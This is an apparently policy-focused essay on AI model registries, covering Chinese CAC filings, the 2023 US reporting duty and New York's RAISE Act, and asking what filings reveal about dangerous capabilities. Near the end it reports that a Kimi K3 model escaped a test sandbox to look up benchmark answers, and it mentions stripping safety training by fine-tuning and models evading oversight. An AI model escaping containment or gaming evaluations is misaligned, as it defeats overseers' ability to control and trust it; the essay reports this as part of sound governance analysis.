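# What mass pre-deployment registration of AI models tells regulators about dangerous capabilities

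## What registration is supposed to tell a regulator

Registration is a legal duty to file specified information about a product or business with a public authority before or at its release. Companies register so that customers and courts can find them. Securities brokers, firms that handle nuclear material and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens also register. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed adding the largest AI models to this list. Several governments now run similar schemes. China had recorded close to a thousand generative AI services by mid-2026, and New York State law provides for a registration portal. The documents a developer submits are its filing, and the record the authority makes from them is the registry entry.

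A regulator might learn from a filing that a model can do something dangerous, or might learn only who made the model and how to reach them. Both kinds of information are useful, and supporters of registries have had both in mind.

### Registration, licensing, notification and incident reports

Under a licensing scheme, a product may not go on the market until an official approves it. Under registration, the developer may release a model once it has filed, and nobody has to judge the model first. Notification only requires the developer to tell the authority that something is happening, such as a large training run, and the developer can go ahead without being entered in a register. Incident reporting happens after something has gone wrong. For example, manufacturers and doctors send reports of medical devices that have harmed patients to MAUDE, a database run by the US Food and Drug Administration.

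In practice, registration and licensing can overlap. Hadfield and her co-authors wanted to make it unlawful to use an unregistered model, so under their scheme a missing entry would block a release just as a missing licence would. The difference is that a registrar checks that the form is complete, while a licensing officer decides whether the product is good enough. That distinction has recently mattered in American politics. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order expressly rules out licensing or preclearance.

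### Frontier models and what makes them dangerous

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues did much to popularize the term in policy with *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), where they applied it to highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. They wrote "could" because the rules they had in mind would apply before anyone knew what a given model was able to do. Lawmakers need a criterion that is easier to measure, and they usually use the amount of computation that went into training.

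A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to mass harm. The US executive order of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), named three: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control by deception.

For weapons, the best-known early case is a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four candidate pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen the order. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) report finding much the same information on Wikipedia. Those chatbots are long obsolete, but any later test faces the same objection, that an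 ability is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already find.

The evidence on cyberattack has changed quickly. Anderljung and colleagues judged in 2023 that the models then on the market did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. By July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could cite a case in which the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A model would escape human control if, for example, it installed itself on new machines and acquired the computing power to keep running there.

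A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually says. Testers might give a model tools for running code and a program with a flaw they already know about, then see whether it produces a working attack. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools or further training. A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because safety training can be removed. Researchers have removed it from Meta's Llama 2 with a modest amount of extra training. The 2023 order therefore covered models that someone could easily modify to be dangerous, whatever safeguards their makers had added.

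### The case for a registry

Anderljung and colleagues started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread. Their example of spread is Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta offered the model's weights (the numbers set during training, which amount to the model itself) to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. A regulator who learns of such a model only after it has spread can do little to control it.

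They therefore wanted registration and reporting duties to give regulators what they called "visibility". They argued that regulators who do not understand an industry regulate the wrong things or write rules that backfire, and that they cannot enforce even good rules without information. Registration was one of several sources of that information, alongside audits and whistleblower protection. The paper is fairly general about what a developer would have to write down.

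Hadfield and her co-authors proposed more specifically that developers confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and face penalties for deceptive answers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, September 2024), a report that Hadfield co-wrote, offers a fuller design. It gives four purposes for a registry: to monitor the technology, to let governments find the models that a rule applies to, to support new rules, and to build expertise among officials. It deliberately leaves out licensing and mandatory standards, on the ground that safety testing was too immature to support them. These are the main fields it proposed.

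| Proposed field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Officials can find the responsible party after an incident |
| Whether outsiders can obtain the weights, data or code | Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public |
| Number of parameters, to within 10% | Size is a rough proxy for general capability |
| Computation used in training, to within 10% | A proxy for capability that developers can measure fairly easily |
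| Amount of training data, to within 5%, and its types | A further proxy |
| Outline of the model's design | An efficient design can outperform a larger model, so size alone misleads |
| Security measures | Thieves who copy the weights can misuse the model |
| Methods and results of evaluations already run | Officials see how developers measure safety, and can hold them to account |
| Intended uses and major alternative uses | Later rules can concentrate on high-risk uses |

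Most of these fields identify the developer or serve as proxies for capability, as McKernon and colleagues acknowledge. They would have preferred to use tests to decide which models must be registered, but they thought the tests available in 2024 were inadequate, so they used thresholds such as 10²⁶ computing operations in training (or 10²³ for models trained mainly on data from high-risk fields such as biology).

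This kind of proxy becomes outdated because, according to the same report, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. If it halves every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about an eighth of that in two years, and a new model with identical abilities would fall well below the threshold. The report's proposal to keep revising the thresholds is reasonable, but it assumes that the regulator can keep up.

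Only the field for evaluation results bears directly on danger. Developers would have to share the results of any evaluations they had conducted, but would not have to conduct any. A company that never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons could leave that part empty and still comply in full. McKernon and colleagues meant this as a stopgap, and recommended making evaluations compulsory once good ones existed.

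Some researchers doubted that regulation should start with registration. Guha and colleagues warned that the criteria for registration may not track risk at all. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 call for a registry, also co-wrote that critique. An earlier brief on the same work, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), favored incident reports and outside audits with government oversight, because these let officials learn about harms and check companies' claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers rather than particular models, which makes a register of models less central.

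### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a similar federal requirement. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The computing threshold was the same 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training activities and plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

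On paper, this went further than a contact directory. The order called for test results on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. But until the government had written its own testing guidance, a company had to report only the results of tests it had chosen to run. McKernon and colleagues took their evaluation field from this order, so the field has the same gap.

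Commerce sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and proposed a standing rule that September in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would notify the department of any training run above the threshold that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. The questions matter more than the notice because officials can use them to ask why a test is missing. The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, so the workload was manageable. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

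### What a registry can supply

Arguments about registries tend to run together four kinds of knowledge or power:

- who made a model, and how to reach them
- what the model can do
- what its maker did about the risks, such as testing it or guarding the weights
- a signed statement that exposes the maker to penalties if it is false

A registry may be worth having for the contact details even if it supplies no information about what models can do. When a company registers in the ordinary way, it names an agent who can accept legal papers, and without that step a lawsuit or an enforcement action cannot begin. Contact details also matter in an emergency. If someone discovers that a widely used model will help with an attack, officials need to know within hours whom to call. Hadfield and her co-authors saw a further benefit in separating scrupulous developers from evasive ones, since a developer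 who avoids an easy form deserves closer scrutiny. They conceded, correctly, that most of those who comply will mean no harm. But a well-meaning developer can still produce an unsafe model, and officials learn only about developers from this kind of sorting.

Penalties for false statements also work without any knowledge of what the model can do. If a company reports security measures that do not exist, or understates the computation it used, a prosecutor can act without proving that the model is dangerous or that anyone came to harm, which would be much harder. As penalties, McKernon and colleagues proposed fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, and Hadfield and her co-authors proposed removal from the register, which would make the model illegal to use under their scheme. These penalties only work if companies have to make definite statements, such as "We stored the weights on an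 isolated network", because a vague one like "We take appropriate measures" can hardly be false.

An official needs some knowledge of a model to interpret information about a company's precautions. A long list of safeguards might come from a company with a dangerous model or from a cautious company with a harmless one.

### When a filing is informative

A filing gives a regulator information about danger only if the maker of a model with a dangerous capability would submit a different filing from the maker of a model without one. If both would submit the same filing, the regulator learns nothing about danger from it, however long it is.

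A likelihood ratio measures how much a filing should change the regulator's odds that a model is dangerous. It is the chance of seeing the filing if the model is dangerous, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model is safe. The regulator multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio to get its new odds.

odds of danger after reading = odds before × P(filing | dangerous) ÷ P(filing | safe)

Suppose a regulator believes that one new frontier model in 50 can give real help with a biological weapon, which is odds of 1 to 49. A company then registers a new model by filing its own name, address and emergency number. The filing would be the same whether the model was dangerous or safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 49, a probability of 2%. A thousand such filings would not change the regulator's estimate for any of the models.

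Suppose the filing reports an alarming result on a biology evaluation, and that 60% of dangerous models would produce such a result, compared with 5% of safe ones. The ratio is 12, so the odds become 12 to 49 and the estimate rises from 2% to about 20%. That is far from proof, but enough to justify a phone call and a second test. A reassuring result on the same evaluation has a ratio of 40 to 95, or about 0.42, and lowers the estimate only from 2% to a little under 1%, because the test misses four in ten dangerous models.

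The figure for training computation falls in between. It helps distinguish frontier models from small ones, but every model on the register has already passed the threshold, so the ratio among them is probably not far from 1.

A regulator should treat an empty evaluation field as a mild warning if companies are more likely to skip the test when they suspect it would find a problem, because the ratio for a blank is then above 1. If companies skip the test for reasons unrelated to what it would find, such as cost, the blank carries no information.

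## China's generative AI filing system

China has registered generative AI services since 2023, long enough to show what a regulator receives and how it uses it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates the rest of the Chinese internet, runs the system. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed its model filing, according to the latest of the CAC's regular notices, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter registration with local CAC offices, meant for products that only call a model someone else has already filed. The earlier totals below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

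| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026 the CAC added 133 services, or about two a day. Local offices registered 224 applications in the same two months, compared with 68 in May and June.

### Who has to file

The filing requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", an older phrase from Chinese internet regulation for anything that could sway or organize a large audience. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) points out that the rules do not define the phrase. In practice, the requirement covers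 every AI service open to the Chinese public, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces, wherever the developer built the model.

The duty to file depends on a model's audience. It applies to a hospital's public chatbot but not to a frontier model that a laboratory uses only in-house, however capable it is, because the Measures do not cover research and internal use. The American reporting duty of 2023 was based on training computation instead, so it would have covered the laboratory's model but not the hospital's chatbot.

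Companies have good reason to comply. Some app stores now ask for a registration number before listing an app. Pi and colleagues describe forced takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. Sabio warns in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies, that the filing can affect a product's model architecture, hosting and launch date.

### From algorithm registration to model filing

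China opened a registry for algorithms in 2022. At first it looked much like the country's registries of construction projects, published books and car colors, most of which record only basic facts. It covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed, and companies could file up to ten working days after launch. China published the first thirty entries that August, and a Carnegie Endowment (2022) commentary lists Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies in the registry.

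The Interim Measures of 2023 required generative AI companies to follow the same procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the fullest account of what happened in practice. Its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, read the official documents and interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described a second, much stricter procedure that had developed alongside the first. One said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." They contradicted one another on some details, and the procedure kept changing, so the sequence below is a typical case from that period.

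A company first completes the algorithm registration online. It uploads its business license, identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, and a self-assessment on the CAC's template. It also describes the product, including the number of monthly users. Matt Sheehan examined the CAC's user manual in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) and found that the CAC also asks which datasets the company trained on and whether the input data include biometric features or personal identities. For many products this is the only step, and the lawyers regarded it as largely a formality.

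If the product is open to the public, the company then files the model through the provincial office of the CAC, with at least five attachments. The last column of this table is an assessment of whether each attachment would change if the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

| Attachment | Contents | Would a dangerous capability change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security self-assessment | The developer's report on its own safety tests | Only if the developer ran tests that nobody asked for |
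| Model service agreement | Terms for users | No |
| Data annotation rules | Instructions for the staff who label training examples | Probably not |
| Keyword blocking list | Words that trigger a block | No |
| Evaluation questions | The questions the developer used to test the model | No |

The dataset list from the first step may reveal more than any of the attachments. A model trained on virus genomes would stand out there if the developer named the data plainly and an official knew what to look for.

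Next, the company opens test accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC passes this work to outside agencies. The CAC does not publish its questions, but all the insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content control comes first. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. No company formally fails, but each keeps adjusting its model until the officials are satisfied. The whole process usually takes two to five months, according to Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 registry records.

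Once the officials are satisfied, the provincial office announces the filing and the CAC adds it to a national list. The public learns little beyond the names of the company and product, the type and purpose of the algorithm, and a filing number.

The CAC publishes only successful registrations. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country in May 2024 and estimated that about 45% had registered. This is the closest available figure to a success rate, but it is a poor guide to refusals because 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions that may never have applied. Without a record of failures, nobody outside the CAC can compare the models that passed with those that officials held back, which would be the obvious way to learn what the review detects.

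### Registration or licensing

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy have drawn nearly opposite conclusions about this system. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, said lawyers had observed that many companies now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices instead of obtaining a license before launch. Sheehan wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that regulators had begun to treat the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model.

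Their disagreement bears on what officials learn, because an official with the power to refuse a model has a reason to examine it.

The evidence on model filing supports Sheehan. Bit Wise concluded that officials get access before release and can keep a model offline, and Pi and colleagues, writing two years later, call the system pre-market approval. But Zhang's description fits other parts of the system. The algorithm registration is close to a formality, and a company that builds on someone else's filed model now only has to register with a local office. The two scholars may have been describing different companies.

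One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering full review only for higher-risk models. The growth of application registrations since then has similarly eased its workload. But whether a product needs full review depends on whether the company trained or modified its own model, which is a poor measure of risk. A small model fine-tuned to recommend recipes needs full review, while a new product using an unmodified frontier model needs only registration.

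### What the filing standard measures

Regulators learn only about the risks a review covers, however strict it is. Since November 1, 2025, the main benchmark for model filings has been a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Government institutes and universities drafted the standard with companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. Standards of this type are formally voluntary, but Pi and colleagues say developers have to meet this one in practice.

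The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A developer must write a bank of test questions that covers every risk, with a minimum number of questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation, health | 50 |
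| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

The question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, and the developer must update it every month. The minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer can choose how to distribute the other 870. The developer also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. The library must have at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each form of discrimination, with no minimum for the other 14 risks.

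Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The second bank stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

To test the model, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and has people judge the answers. Software judges the answers to another draw of at least 1,000. In each test, at least 90% of the model's unfiltered answers must be acceptable. The assessor also draws at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer.

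The 31 risks do not include help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or escape from human control. The nearest entries are promoting terrorism, endangering national security, harming someone's health, and a general entry for other illegal content. An assessor could reasonably use one of these to reject an answer that explained how to make a nerve agent, but developers do not have to ask their models that question. Most of the entries also concern what a text expresses, so an accurate protocol for growing a pathogen could fall outside them if it does not promote anything.

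The standard's technical requirements also say that developers must inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and audit their code for security flaws. These checks protect the model from attackers but don't measure what an attacker could do with it.

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard* (Bit Wise) traces the standard to a technical document of February 2024. That document told developers to pay attention to whether a model could deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons, but gave no details of how to test for these dangerous capabilities. The May 2024 draft of the standard dropped the passage, and the final list of risks does not restore it. The drafters evidently knew about these risks, so the omission was probably deliberate.

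### What a 90% pass rate permits

In a test of 1,000 questions, a 90% pass rate allows 100 unacceptable answers, which can all be concentrated in a few areas. A risk with the minimum 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 would have about 25 in a random draw of 1,000. A model could therefore fail every question on four such risks and still pass if it answered the rest acceptably.

Adding weapons to the list would therefore achieve little if the pass mark stayed the same. Suppose the CAC required 50 of the 2,000 questions to be about nerve agents and pathogens. A model that answered all 50 helpfully, and everything else acceptably, would still pass with a score of 97.5%. A useful test would need a separate pass mark for each severe risk.

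Raising the overall mark would not solve the problem either. Suppose that a model answers all 1,000 questions acceptably, and that *p* is its true failure rate on questions of this kind. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A perfect score is thus compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. That rate might be tolerable for offensive remarks, but one useful answer about weapons may be all a user needs, and a determined user can keep asking. At a failure rate of 0.3%, someone who made 231 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success.

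The 0.3% limit also holds only for the kinds of question in the bank, because the calculation treats the 1,000 questions as a random sample of what users might ask. If the bank contains nothing on virology, a model with a perfect score could still give dangerous answers to anywhere from 0% to 100% of virology questions.

The method of questioning further limits what the results show. Bit Wise pointed out that the tests in the 2024 draft ask a question and grade the answer, without deliberately trying to get a bad answer from the model. The output tests in the final standard also include no elicitation, so a model that can write an exploit but refuses gets the same mark as one that can't.

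A model with dangerous capabilities is therefore about as likely to pass as one without them. A more capable model may even pass more easily, because it is probably better at following the instructions it learned in safety training.

### How far officials can check the answers

Developers run the standard's tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody did. Bit Wise also cited an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that a company could train on forbidden data and hide this from regulators.

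NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial offices of the CAC often demanded better results than the draft standard required. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. These figures suggest that the review is strict about content, but a larger question bank on the same subjects would still reveal nothing about hacking.

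It is less clear that officials can verify technical claims, and Pi and colleagues call their ability to check such detailed submissions uncertain. Sheehan's paper describes a Wall Street Journal report that CAC officials at an early meeting with ByteDance understood so little about algorithms that the company's representatives resorted to metaphors. Officials have had several years of practice since then, and test accounts now let them see a model's answers for themselves instead of relying on paperwork alone. Reading those answers is a reasonable way to check political content, which a censor can recognize on sight, but judging whether a synthesis route for a toxin would work requires training in chemistry.

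### What 6,000 records leave out

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, analyzed the public records up to November 2025. At the end of 2025, the lists of filed services and registered applications together had only 1,183 entries, so most of the 6,000 must come from the older algorithm registration.

The main limitation is that each entry covers a family of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry, "DeepSeek", in the data on generative AI services. Pi and colleagues, who also searched the algorithm registry, found two registrations for the company. The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the release that made DeepSeek famous. The register recorded that the company offered a chatbot, but not that the chatbot's abilities had jumped.

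On paper, the system covers updates. Developers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and the standard calls for a new in-house safety assessment after an "important" update. The standard does not define "important", and a developer can meet the requirement by keeping the assessment in its own records. Qian found that only a few developers had refiled for new versions, all in 2022 and 2023. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to one of more than 1,100 existing filings. Updates also go unreviewed in other regimes, including the American one for medical devices.

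The public dates are also about three months late, because an entry appears only after the review. The surge in new models that followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 reached the register about six months after that release. The delay matters more to outsiders who use the lists to follow the industry than to the CAC, which has the documents from the day a company submits them.

The lists of filed services and registered applications omit companies' internal use of AI, military research, and services that Chinese companies run abroad. They also omit some products inside China. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products by July 2026. The two lists then held about 1,600 entries, so at least 12,000 of those products cannot have been on either one. Some may have been in the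 older algorithm registry, and the digest does not give the number that had broken the filing rules.

Local governments pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities offer one-time payments of between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. These payments probably improve coverage by giving companies that might have ignored the rules a reason to follow them. They also fill the lists with products that exist partly to earn the subsidy, which leaves regulators with more entries to sort through when looking for a few dangerous models. Qian warns against reading the totals as a measure of innovation.

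The payments may also weaken the review. City governments that spend money to attract AI companies and cite the number of local filings as a sign of success have little reason to welcome a long delay over a risk the national standard does not mention.

### Kimi

The Beijing company Moonshot released several Kimi models in 2025, including K1.5 and K2, and they appear as a single entry in Qian's data.

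On October 23, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API, and promised to publish the full weights by November 4. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the open release less useful to criminals. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes this step in the context of growing fears of AI-powered hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

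| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

One Kimi update more than doubled the model's hacking score, even after Moonshot had tried to lower it. If the register still treats Kimi as a family, both versions have the same entry. A new filing would not have helped much, because the standard does not cover hacking. Moonshot already had the figures, and officials could have obtained them by adding one question to the form. Unless the company told them privately, officials could learn the figures only from its public announcement.

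Constantin also mentions that in August the earlier K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. The incident concerns human control of AI, which the standard has no category for.

Publishing the model's weights further weakens regulators' control over it, because a filing covers a service that a company offers to the Chinese public. People abroad who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the keyword filters or monitoring staff that the standard requires of Moonshot.

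### The power to hold a model back

Despite these gaps, the Chinese system gives officials powers that most registration regimes lack. A developer that wants to serve the public must first open its model to officials, who can keep it off the market if they are not satisfied, without having to prove in court that it is dangerous. Under the 2026 American executive order, developers choose whether to give the government early access. Bit Wise suggested that a licensing system like China's could become a formidable tool for governing the risks of frontier models.

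Regulators have added new concerns to the system before. In 2020 a magazine exposé described how delivery algorithms pushed couriers to run red lights, and the CAC later wrote protections for workers into its rules on recommendation algorithms. The delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me then explained in their public registry entries how they had relaxed their deadlines. Meituan reported that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan found only anecdotal evidence about the couriers' conditions, which suggested they were still grueling. Even so, once the rules named a specific harm, companies wrote about it in their filings.

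More recently, on April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued a rule for AI services that imitate human companions. According to a University of Cologne law blog, the agencies were concerned about emotional dependence. The rule took effect in July. By the end of October, the CAC had counted a companion service separately in its notice of new filings, which gave a new kind of risk its own place in the system less than seven months after the rule was issued.

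Dangerous capabilities have not had the same treatment. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. The filing standard took effect weeks later with the same 31 risks it had contained since April. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, calls for risk monitoring and safety assessments of AI (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026), but only in general terms. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026), Chinese rules reach training data, models and especially outputs, but AI agents "not at all". Agents are the systems most able to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish.

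Covering these risks would require adding technical tests to the filing, since more questions would not be enough. British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, according to NIST, the US standards agency. An official could not have learned this through a chat account. Such tests need tools, computing power and specialists, and the CAC could hardly run them on two new services a day. But it would only need to test models from the few Chinese companies that train near the frontier, whose names and addresses are already in the register. It would still have to test each major version and extend the filing requirement to models that companies use only in-house.

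Officials may already have added questions about malware or pathogens to their own tests, but outsiders cannot tell because the CAC does not publish them. A broader law could settle the matter, and in July 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission called for faster progress on such a law.

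## State laws in New York, California and Illinois

From January 1, 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will bar large AI companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have registered with it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California has had a similar law since January 2026, and Illinois will have one from the start of 2027.

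Under the New York and California laws, companies test their own models, publish some of their findings and send the state a little more in confidence. Registration is the smallest part of this process. Unlike officials in China, state officials do not put questions to a model before its release.

### New York's disclosure statement

Under the New York law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers register, by filing a disclosure statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

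Section 1428 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), sets out what the statement must identify:

- the developer and every name under which it does business
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- if the developer or its parent is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who held such a stake in the past five years
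- if the parent is publicly traded, everyone who owns 50% or more of the developer
- a first, second and third contact person, with contact details

None of these items describes what a model can do, so the statement does not change a regulator's estimate of the danger. The list of owners could still matter, because it might show that a hostile government has a stake in a company that holds valuable model weights.

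The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. Releasing a new model does not change the names and addresses in the statement, so a company could release ten models in two years without updating it. In China's register, an entry at least names a family of models.

A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general might be able to seek more by treating an unfiled statement as a missing document, which carries a higher penalty under the act. Most companies will probably register anyway, since the statement costs them little. They also share the cost of running the office, which will publish a list of the companies that have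 filed.

DIGIT can ask for more than names and addresses. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and another section lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably add a question about test results without new legislation. The registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, but neither EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) nor Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) mentions a question about a model's abilities.

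### The safety framework and the transparency report

What New York learns about danger will come mostly from two documents that developers publish on their own websites. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires every large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must explain in detail how the company:

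- uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them
- adds safeguards according to the results
- reviews those results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses outside assessors
- revises the framework
- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering
- identifies and responds to safety incidents
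- makes sure that its staff follow these procedures
- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

The transparency report covers a single model, and the developer must publish it before or when it releases the model. A longer document, such as a system card (the technical report that many companies already issue with a model), also meets the requirement.

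| Who must publish it | Contents of the transparency report |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Website; a way for people to get in touch; release date; languages; types of output, such as text or images; intended uses; restrictions on use |
| Large developers only | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments done under the framework, their results, the part outside evaluators played, and other steps taken under the framework |

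The items in the first row would look much the same for a dangerous model as for a safe one. The summary of test results in the second row, however, can change with what the tests found. The requirements in that row also go further than the 2023 federal reporting duty, which covered only the tests a company had chosen to run. A large developer in New York must commit in writing to assessing its models, and it breaks the law if it skips an assessment promised in its framework.

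But the developer still chooses the tests and the thresholds. California's law has almost the same wording, and its legislators knew that it left these choices to developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

The choice of threshold makes a large difference to what a reader can learn. In the earlier biology example, a pass on a test that catches 60% of dangerous models lowered the estimate of danger from 2% to a little under 1%. Now suppose that a developer sets its threshold so high that only 10% of dangerous models cross it, and almost no safe ones do. The likelihood ratio for a pass is about 0.9, and the estimate falls only from 2% to 1.8%. Both companies would publish a sentence saying that the model had stayed below the threshold.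 (If a model did cross the higher one, that would be very strong evidence of danger, but nine dangerous models in ten would not.)

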